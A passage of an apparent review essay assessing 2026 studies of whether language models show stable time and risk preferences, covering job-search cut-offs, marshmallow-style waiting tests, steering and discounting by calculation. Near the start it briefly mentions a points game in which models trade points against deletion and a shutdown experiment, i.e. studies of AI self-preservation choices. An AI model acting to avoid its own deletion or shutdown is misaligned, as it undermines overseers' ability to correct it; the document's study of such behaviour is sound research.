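In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) kept the text identical to rule out reactions to particular words. While a model processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", they added an internal signal associated with pleasant or unpleasant states. They then switched the signal off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven open models, the choice shifted reliably with the strength of the signal. The shift was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model seems to have treated the signal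 as a fact about the zone rather than about itself.

The same doubt applies to the points game, because a model could trade points against deletion in an orderly way while playing an AI character that wants to survive. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that existing tests do not adequately distinguish pleasure and pain in models from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

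## Choices made over many steps: job search and waiting

A cut-off can also be the best way to act on a time preference. An unemployed worker who refuses every job below $200 a day is following a threshold rule, but the exact solution to the worker's problem could be the same rule. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, used a problem of this kind to estimate how patient language models are when one decision affects many later periods. The multi-round games of Abels and colleagues give reason to doubt that patience measured in single questions carries over to such problems.

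### The lowest wage worth accepting

The problem comes from a 1970 model by the economist John McCall. In each period, an unemployed worker receives one job offer. The worker can accept it and earn the offered wage in every period from then on, or refuse it, collect a benefit b, and see a new offer in the next period. The discount factor β is the weight of a payment one period later (not the β of the quasi-hyperbolic function).

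The worker's best policy is to accept any wage above a cut-off w\*, which economists call the reservation wage. At the cut-off, accepting and refusing are worth the same:

w\* − b = [β / (1 − β)] × E[max(w − w\*, 0)]

The left side is what the worker loses today by refusing. On the right, w is the next offer and E is the average over all possible offers, so the last term is the expected rise in the wage. The fraction β / (1 − β) is the present value of $1 received every period, starting with the next.

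Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $300 a day, the benefit is $100, and the worker's cut-off is $200. Refusing $200 costs the worker $100 today. Tomorrow's offer has a 50% chance of being higher than $200, and if it is, it will be $50 higher on average, so the expected gain is $25 a day. If the offer is lower, the worker can refuse again and is no worse off than today. The equation becomes 100 = 25 × β / (1 − β), which gives β = 0.8. A cut-off of $150 would give β = 0.47.

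As with a choice list, the calculation gives a discount factor even for an agent that has never considered the future. We can again test for discounting by changing the problem and checking whether the cut-off moves as the equation predicts. The table compares the discounter with an agent whose cut-off is always $200 and one whose cut-off is the midpoint between the benefit and the average offer.

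| Change to the problem | Discounter (β = 0.8) | Fixed cut-off | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $200 | $150 |
| Benefit rises to $150 | $218 | $200 | $175 |
| Every offer rises by $50 | $234 | $200 | $175 |
| Offers range from $50 to $350 | $217 | $200 | $150 |
| 10% chance each day that all income ends | $185 | $200 | $150 |

A wider range of offers raises the cut-off because the discounter can refuse the bad ones and keep the good ones. A chance that everything ends lowers the cut-off because it makes waiting riskier. An analyst would calculate β = 0.80 from the fixed agent's choices in the first row, 0.64 in the third and 0.89 in the last, although the agent's rule never changed.

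### What eight models did

Cook and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and the research institute AllenAI. Each experiment fixed the benefit, the average and spread of the offers, and the chance that the game would end. The prompt stated these values and one current offer, and the model answered "yes" or "no". The researchers then repeated the question with other offers. The models therefore had to consider many periods, but they never had to refuse an offer and then deal with the next one.

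Cook and colleagues counted a set of answers as having a cut-off if it passed three tests. First, a step with one acceptance rate below it and another above it had to fit the answers better than a single rate, by the Bayesian information criterion. Second, the acceptance rate had to be higher above the step. Third, the model had to make errors less than half the time on each side. They then searched for a β that would make the cut-off optimal.

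The next table gives the number of cut-offs in their regressions and the share for which they found a β. The last four columns show how many dollars the cut-off moved when each feature of the problem rose by one standard deviation.

| Model | Cut-offs | With a β | Benefit | Average offer | Spread | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 81% | +26 | +30 | +5 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 71% | +33 | +24 | +1 | +1 |
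| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 60% | +29 | +27 | +1 | 0 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 68% | +11 | +42 | +1 | 0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 43% | +4 | +47 | −1 | −1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 44% | +4 | +48 | +1 | +1 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 82% | +17 | +38 | +4 | +6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Almost none | −5 | +40 | −18 | +2 |

Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models, had a cut-off in nearly every experiment, while Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost everything. Excluding Mistral, no β could explain about 36% of the cut-offs, usually because they were below the benefit. No degree of impatience can justify such a cut-off, because a worker who accepts less than the benefit loses money today and on every later day. The two Phi models that reason before they answer did worse than the plain version. Reasoning also failed to produce orderly choice surfaces in *Sparks of Rationality*.

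Where a β existed, the average for most models and prompts was between 0.2 and 0.8 per period, which is one day in the job-search prompt. At β = 0.5 a day, $100 in a week is worth 78 cents now. That implies far more impatience than people show, and it is hard to reconcile with the yearly rates of 4% to 11% that *EconEvals* found in its models. Within a single model and prompt, the standard deviation of the estimates was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, which is too much variation to support the phrase "stable discounting patterns" in the paper's introduction.

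### Did the cut-offs move as they should?

Most of these models did not use a fixed cut-off, since their cut-offs rose with the average offer and usually with the benefit. But the cut-offs hardly changed with the spread of offers or the chance of ending. The midpoint rule would produce this pattern, and it fits the two Mistral Small models especially well. The two reasoning versions of Phi 4 come closer to an even simpler rule of accepting anything better than the average offer.

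Impatience could also explain the flat responses, because a worker who cares little about the future has little reason to respond to later offers or risks. In the example, a discounter with β = 0.5 raises its cut-off by only $7 when the range of offers widens and lowers it by only $6 when there is a 10% chance of ending. The flat responses are therefore the strongest evidence of a simple rule in models with a high estimated β.

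The evidence for a real discount factor is strongest for Gemma 3, which had a β of about 0.8 in the job-search prompt. It set a higher cut-off when the spread of offers was wider, and its β didn't depend on the average offer, the spread or the chance of ending. But a model's patience should not depend on the size of the unemployment benefit, and Gemma 3's β fell by 0.26 when the benefit was higher than the average offer. Its cut-off also failed to fall when the game was more likely to end. Phi 4's β was less stable, falling by 0.21 with a rise of one standard deviation in the benefit and rising by 0.19 with the same rise in the average offer.

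A more basic problem with calling these numbers preferences is that the model was instructed to maximise its lifetime income, or given an equivalent instruction in the other versions of the prompt. A dollar on day 50 adds as much to lifetime income as a dollar today if the worker is alive to receive it. Apart from the stated chance of death, the model therefore has no reason to discount, and the right answer is β = 1. In the last row of the first table, a worker following the instruction would hold out for about $225. A model that accepts $200 gets β = 0.89, as if it discounted by 11% a day, but it may just have underestimated the value of waiting. Few people could work out the right cut-off in their heads, and the models without built-in reasoning had to answer with one word.

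### The same problem as a job, a trade or an asset

Many of the models recognised the job-search prompt as McCall's problem. To make this less likely, Cook and colleagues wrote two disguised versions, in which the model was selling either a good or a financial asset that paid a regular dividend. The estimated β differed between versions even though the mathematics was the same. When the benefit was no higher than the average offer and the other features were at their averages, Mistral Small 3.1's β was 0.18 in the asset version and 0.64 in the job version, while Phi 4's was 0.58 in the asset version and 0.20 in the job version.

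The researchers suggest that the difference could reflect what each model knows about McCall's problem, and that the disguised versions could show the model's underlying patience, but they concede that other interpretations are possible. If knowledge of the textbook solution explains the difference, it is hard to explain why that single solution made some models more patient and others less so.

Disguising the task had a more predictable effect in the paper's other experiment, the dictator game. Most models offered the other player close to half. When the researchers rewrote the game as a currency trade, the offers generally moved towards zero, the choice that pays the model most.

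Personas generally had little effect in either setting. The 60 fictional characters accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game, but only about 1% of the variation in the job search. Steering with directions for risk tolerance and patience moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. In the dictator game, strong steering had affected even Gemma 3.

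Cook and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's complexity, and suggest that patience may be spread too widely through some models for one direction to capture it. They also point out that the chance of the game ending makes patience hard to separate from risk. The way β is measured probably adds to the difficulty. In the dictator game, the model's answer is the quantity of interest, so any shift is visible. In the job search, β is derived from a cut-off, which is itself estimated from many separate answers. If steering makes those answers slightly less orderly, there may be no β to measure.

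### A marshmallow test with twenty decisions

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) does make the model decide repeatedly. It imitates the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a better reward if they waited. At each of 20 steps, the model was told that another minute had passed and replied "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2 points.

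The researchers used one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and varied four things:

- the age of the character it played (child, adult, senior or none given)
- how much the character wanted sweets (craves them, likes them, neutral or none given)
- whether it could see what other agents had chosen
- whether it had to ask itself questions before deciding or was merely allowed to

These make 64 combinations, which the researchers ran 19,200 times in total. The model waited to the end in 76% of runs, ate at the first decision in 12.5%, and ate at a later decision in 11.6%.

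Discounting does not easily explain those later failures. At the start, the agent compares 1 point now with 2 points in about 20 minutes. Ten minutes later, the 2 points are ten minutes away, so waiting is more attractive. With any of the three standard discount functions, an agent that waits at the first step should wait at every later one. Random errors could explain some of the later eating, but they should become rarer as the reward approaches.

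The character described in the prompt affected the model's choices far more than anything else. At each step, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for a child than for an adult, and roughly 30 times higher for a character that craved sweets than for a neutral one. When the prompt mentioned neither an age nor a craving, the model waited to the end almost every time. Much of the apparent impatience therefore came from the model acting as the prompt implied the character would.

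The other two factors had small effects. The model finished 74% of runs when it had to question itself and 78% when questioning was optional. It finished 75.4% when it could see other agents and 76.3% when it could not. Manakina and colleagues emphasise that isolation lowered the odds of eating by 22% per step, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than the difference in completion rates, which was less than one percentage point.

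The same team extended the test to eight models in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). Across 84,540 runs, which appear to include the original ones, about one in six ended early. Seeing other agents now made no difference (odds ratio 0.99), while the child and senior characters still ate much more often than the adult. GPT-4o-mini almost never ate. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks in eating, one early and one late. The late peak came when the larger reward was nearly due, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

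The explanations the models wrote before eating suggest that they were imitating people. Child characters mostly mentioned temptation (54% of their explanations), and seniors mostly mentioned costs and benefits (64%). About 11% of all explanations mentioned fatigue or boredom, rising to 20% in the last few minutes, although a language model doesn't tire. Bogdanov and colleagues treat the explanations as text, not as causes of the models' choices, and think the models most likely learned from people how to write about self-control.

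Neither experiment can yield a discount rate, because the wait was always 20 steps and the larger reward was always double the smaller one. An agent that ignores time and takes the larger number would get a perfect score. The steps also pass as quickly as the model can reply, so waiting only requires the model to write more text. The test measures whether a model can stick to a plan over a long exchange, how strongly it plays a role, and how it reacts to other agents. Patience may also affect the result, but the design can't isolate its effect.

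### When a preferred outcome is the prize

A preference may not affect what a model does next, even if it fits the model's choices very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's answers, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94%.

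The researchers then used the outcomes as prizes. A model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and the prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which prize each was written for.

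Work done for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and that work won 77% of comparisons, so the models could do better work. Neither larger gaps between the two prizes nor letting the models reason before writing the essay made a difference.

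When success would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated prize. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the models' rankings. Conscientiousness could also explain the main result, since a conscientious translator would do equally good work for a charity she likes and one she doesn't. The result shows that a ranking need not act as an incentive, but the ranking could still influence a decision about the outcome itself, such as which charity to fund.

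The outcomes were government policies and lives saved among followers of different religions, people of different countries and animals of different species. None concerned time, so the study did not test whether a model that prefers $50 today to $80 in 100 days would work harder for the $50.

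## Changes of prompt, role and calculation

Steady answers are one sign of a preference, but a model can have good reason to answer differently when the prompt changes. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues tested how far a short instruction could shift a model's patience. They used the eight-row list described at the start. Each row offers 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week, and that sum falls from 20 cents in the first row to 13 in the last. The model replied only with the number of the first row in which it would wait.

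The researchers tested the model with one instruction to be "future-oriented" and another to be "present-oriented". They converted each answer into a discount factor, the weight of the later payment relative to the sooner one. They subtracted the average under the present-oriented instruction from the average under the future-oriented one. The factor could range only from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33.

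Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to that maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The answer format may partly explain this. A low number means patience on this list, since a model that switches at row 2 is waiting for one extra cent. A model that answers without working this out could easily associate the future with a higher number. Asking for a separate choice in each row would avoid the problem and reveal any switching back and forth.

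A shift of zero can also have different causes. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial, which would earn a perfect score for stability, but they may have been repeating a stock answer. Like other lists with fixed dates, this one cannot show whether a model weighed the delay.

### Goals, roles and wording

Telling a model to be future-oriented gives it a goal. A patient model and an impatient one should both wait if they follow the instruction, so the shift in choices measures whether the model obeys and whether it can work out what a patient answer would be. The shift is little evidence of what the model would choose without the instruction.

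Other prompts in the study assigned a role. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini favoured the later payment as a finance minister and the sooner one as a person living through a national disaster. The disaster prompt changed the facts as well as the role by describing resources as scarce, which is a sensible reason to want money early. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe made no difference. Differences between roles don't count against a stable preference, because a model can play a character without its own preference changing. But they make such a preference harder to find, especially as the effect of a role can vary between models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the same character made one Qwen3 model less patient and another more patient when they reasoned.

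A shift in a model's choices is clear evidence against stable preferences only when it follows a change that shouldn't matter to the decision. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the shutdown experiment, separate such changes from others. In their basic question, a model chooses between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that the model finds as good as the gamble. It should be close to 10 tokens for a risk-neutral model, which chooses by average winnings alone.

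Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a person. The researchers treat choosing for a person as a different decision, because a model that believes people are cautious should choose cautiously for them. Their stability test uses changes such as writing "5 in 10 times" instead of "50%". For time, the equivalent would be writing "28 days" instead of "four weeks".

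Deciding what is irrelevant still takes judgement. For example, one of the benchmark's variants adds that a financial adviser will review the answer, and the sure payment might be easier to defend to an adviser. The prompts in the time-orientation study all changed more than the wording, so the shifts it found are not evidence that models lack stable time preferences. Its follow-up conversations, in which some models answered the same question twice, provide better evidence.

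### Simulated people and familiar questions

In one of those conversations, DeepSeek first chose to wait once the sooner payment had fallen to 14 cents. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had "simulated what a likely human response would be". It also identified the questions as a classic experiment and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. Given the same list again, it switched at 16 cents and said both answers were plausible for a person. Qwen3 moved from row 5 to row 4 and gave a similar explanation.

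These are large differences if the answers reflect a discount rate. With exponential discounting, $100 in a year is worth between 20 and 70 cents today if the switch is at 14 cents, and between $2 and $6 if it is at 16 cents.

DeepSeek's account of its own choice remains weak evidence of how it chose. It wrote that it had calculated that people start to wait for an increase of about 30%, "from 14 to 20", but that increase is 43%. An experimenter could still test whether a model is imitating people. If it simulates a new person in each conversation, its answers should agree within a conversation but differ between conversations about as much as people differ from each other. If it has one preference and some random error, its answers should vary both within and between conversations. The test is imperfect because a model can see its earlier answers in the conversation and may stick to them.

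Language models may also have trained on the questions that researchers use to test them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) raise this concern in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, especially for models whose developers don't disclose the training data. The 27-item questionnaire from the heroin study, for example, has been in print since 1999. A model that had learned typical answers to it could produce a steady, human-looking discount rate without comparing the sooner and later rewards.

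Changing the amounts in an item can help detect memorised answers. For example, the choice between $31 today and $85 in 7 days could become one between $37 today and $101 in 7 days. The two options have equal value at almost the same k in both versions (0.249 and 0.247), so nearly every hyperbolic discounter would make the same choice in both, but an answer memorised for $31 and $85 would no longer help.

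Changing the numbers doesn't hide the type of question, however, and DeepSeek recognised the type. A harder test would disguise the question, for example as a choice between two contracts with different payment dates. If the answers stay the same, familiarity is a less likely explanation. But if they change, the cause is unclear, because the disguise may have altered something relevant. The job-search experiment had this problem when its disguised versions produced different discount factors.

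### Discounting by calculation

A model can also be consistent because it does the same calculation every time. Suppose it assumes that money earns 5% a year and converts every payment into its value today. It chooses $1,200 in three years over $1,000 now, because $1,200 / 1.05³ is $1,037. If the delay is four years, it chooses the $1,000, because $1,200 / 1.05⁴ is $987. Its choices stay the same if an experimenter multiplies both amounts by 100 or moves both dates five years later. An exponential function with a rate of 5% would fit every choice. GPT-5's choices in *EconEvals* look much like this, with an implied rate of about 5% at every delay.

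Choosing by calculating interest may be right for an assistant acting for someone with a savings account. But a model can do this without any preference about waiting, so the fitted discount rate could fail to predict its choices when the assumed interest rate changes or the calculation no longer applies.

An experimenter could start by stating a different interest rate. If savings accounts pay 10%, the $1,200 in three years is worth only $902 today, and the calculating model takes the $1,000. A person who dislikes waiting might also take it, since $1,000 saved at 10% grows to $1,331 in three years, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. The test works better with something the recipient can't save or sell, such as a meal that must be eaten on the day. The bank's rate has no bearing on how many meals now are worth a larger number later, so a model that still applies it is following a formula.

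Health has no market interest rate. Offered a choice between 10 migraine-free days this year and 12 such days three years from now, the calculating model might still apply 5% and wait, since 12 / 1.05³ is 10.4 days. It might also look for another rate or decline to choose. A different rate for health would not be suspicious by itself, because an agent can reasonably be more patient about one thing than another. A model that gave orderly answers about money but became more willing to wait for health as the delay grew would be more suspicious.

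Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning could change even the shape of its discount curve. If it can't write out a compound interest calculation, it might use simple interest instead, adding 5% of the original sum for each year. The table shows the later amount equivalent to $1,000 today under each method.

| Wait | Compound interest at 5% | Simple interest at 5% | Yearly compound rate implied by the simple sum |
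|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,050 | $1,050 | 5.0% |
| 5 years | $1,276 | $1,250 | 4.6% |
| 10 years | $1,629 | $1,500 | 4.1% |
| 20 years | $2,653 | $2,000 | 3.5% |

The simple-interest calculations exactly match those of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 per year. The same model could therefore look exponential when it can work through the calculation and hyperbolic when it must reply with one letter, even if its time preferences stayed the same. GPT-4o looked hyperbolic in one-letter answers, and GPT-5 looked exponential when it gave reasons, but the models and prompts differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

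Models don't always do this calculation when given room to reason. GPT-4 became more patient when it explained its choices, while Qwen3-4B moved towards the sooner payment. The irregular choice surfaces in *Sparks of Rationality* also suggest that many models don't calculate present values consistently, if at all.

### Steadier choices about risk

The best evidence that calculation can make models consistent comes from the risk benchmark. Mikaelson and colleagues asked 15 OpenAI models to choose between the 20-token gamble and sure payments of 5 to 15 tokens. They varied the order of the options, the answer format, whether all the sure payments appeared together, and whether the model explained itself.

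The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 if it takes the sure payment when the two options tie at 10. The newer models' answers also depended less on how the researchers asked the question.

Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure payments together and when they explained their answers. Both conditions make it easier to work out the gamble's average and compare it with the alternative. The researchers suggest that newer models are steadier because they maximise expected value, the average payout, whatever the format. But the effect of showing all the payments together has another possible explanation. Ten tokens is halfway between 5 and 15, so a model that switches in the middle of any list would look risk-neutral.

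Among four current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 responded little to changes in order, layout or wording (the wording scores cover only the steadiest 80% of variants). Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure payments appeared together. The paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the paper's scores measure spread, so higher scores mean less stability.

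Better arithmetic does not fully explain the difference between older and newer models. The researchers compared seven older models with their successors. For five of the older models, at least 93% of the answers that went against the expected value had stated one, and the stated values were rarely wrong. Those models more often chose against the number because of details of the scenario, whereas most of their successors followed it. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which the researchers concede may not reflect how the models decided.

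Other rules can also produce stability. In some scenarios, a bad result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Answers in these scenarios avoided the risk even when that meant a lower average, yet changes in wording moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In scenarios that named no consequence and left the model to decide how bad a low number was, changes in wording moved answers by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that stability comes from applying one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

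Even the steadiest models do not apply the same rule everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but when it was worth $10 million, the model accepted a sure sum about 8% lower.

The benchmark tests choices about risk, and its result may not extend to choices about time. A gamble's description contains every number needed to calculate its average payoff, but a model choosing between dates has to assume an interest rate, as Qwen3-8B did when choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Two models could do the same calculation correctly and still disagree because one assumed 3% and the other 10%. Stating the rate in half of the prompts would show whether having it makes models' choices about time steadier.

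### Human-like patterns from arithmetic alone

Calculation, rather than imitation, might also explain some of the resemblance between models and people. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. The training data contained no sentences or human choices, but the numbers in the equations were distributed like probabilities and sums of money in real life.

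The researchers then took questions from two experiments in which people chose between sooner and later payments. They gave the model the present-value calculation for each option, with the yearly discount factor fixed at 0.85, and recorded its internal numbers. They used a regression on those numbers to predict how often people had chosen each option. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained.

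| Basis for the prediction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's internal numbers | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| The same after training on corrupted answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| The same before any training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Internal numbers of Llama 3 70B, a general language model | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B's own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |

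The comparison with hyperbolic discounting is uneven because the regression combined hundreds of internal numbers using weights fitted to human choices, while the hyperbola had only a discount rate to adjust. Correct arithmetic also explains only part of the success, because the version trained on corrupted answers did nearly as well in the first experiment.

The last two rows of the table show that such a fit implies little about a model's own behaviour. Llama's internal numbers predicted people's choices very well, but Llama's own choices hardly resembled theirs. The small model made no choices.

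When the researchers reduced the model's internal representations of different discount factors to a single scale, the points roughly followed a hyperbolic curve, although the training equations contained no such curve. This fits Enke and colleagues' finding that people's answers follow a hyperbolic curve in tasks with no delay.

The paper treats a daily discount factor of 0.99 as equivalent to a yearly factor of 0.85, but 0.99 a day compounds to about 0.03 a year. This weakens the result as evidence about time, because if the researchers used the daily factor for short delays, they had already built steeper discounting of those delays into their inputs.

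### What counts as a preference

One view is that a preference is whatever consistent choices reveal, whether the model makes them by calculating, following a cut-off or copying a textbook. By this definition, even the thresholds in the shutdown experiment could express preferences. The approach uses only what researchers can observe, which is why economists have long applied it to people.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply it to 12 models choosing between investments in one-letter answers. They assume that an investment's value to the model is

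V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected yearly return in percent, σ is its standard deviation (how widely the return varies), and β is the model's dislike of risk. For example, a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% is as good as a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% when β is 0.0057. The models' estimates ran from about 0.003 to 0.011, so some would take the safer investment and others the riskier one.

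All 12 models preferred investments with both a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings were almost never circular. But when the two investments were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original pair. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. Every investment covers a year, so the study does not test time preference.

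*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* seems to contradict even this limited stability. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. If the person would pay $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both cost the same, the second should need a $60 price cut to be equally attractive.

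In 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than sampling error could explain. For every model, the researchers rejected the claim that one set of dollar values could fit all the answers.

However, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons. This is close to what Buchanan and Foster found, since the order mostly stays the same while the amounts change. This study doesn't test time preference either, because a longer flight isn't a later reward. It also concerns the models' judgements about someone else, which could be inconsistent even if the models' own preferences were consistent.

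The same check would work for time. A model might answer that $80 in 100 days is worth $40 today, which gives money at that delay a weight of 0.5. If the model discounts at a fixed rate, it should then say that the $80 must rise by $20 to match $50 today. If it says $5 instead, the implied weight is 0.59, and no single discount rate fits both answers.

People who think a preference must have a common cause that carries over to new settings need more evidence than consistent choices. They would ask whether whatever makes a model wait for $80 also affects its advice about careers or maintenance. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports evidence of such a cause. The researchers found an internal direction that separated short-term from long-term text answers, then tested it on a different task, in which a user asks whether to take a sum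 now or a larger one later. The test used 768 questions in each condition, varying the ratio between the sums, the delay and the overall amounts. The paper reports that the direction also changed the model's advice on these questions.

However, a direction that only makes the model more likely to recommend waiting would also affect both tasks. To rule this out, an analyst would have to check whether the advice still varies sensibly with amount and delay after steering.

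Requiring a preference to carry over to every setting may be too strict. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person can gamble with money and be careful with their health. Few would conclude that this person has no attitude to risk. The requirement is more reasonable when the new setting involves the same kind of outcome, for example when an agent answers a questionnaire about money and then manages a budget.

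A more sceptical view is that models only imitate. DeepSeek's explanation supports this view, and so does the influence of fictional characters on choices in the marshmallow test. The low discount rates of many newer models are harder to explain as imitation of ordinary people, who discount more steeply, but those models could be imitating economists or financial advisers instead. The view can be tested only if we specify in advance whom the model imitates, because otherwise it would fit any answer.

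Evidence that a model learned its choices also leaves open whether they express preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen value of β, and its choices then closely matched the target. Someone who defines preferences by consistent choices would say the model now has a new attitude to risk, while a sceptic would say it has learned to copy a formula. Someone looking for a common cause would want to know whether a model retrained to be cautious with investments also becomes more cautious about medical treatments or job offers.
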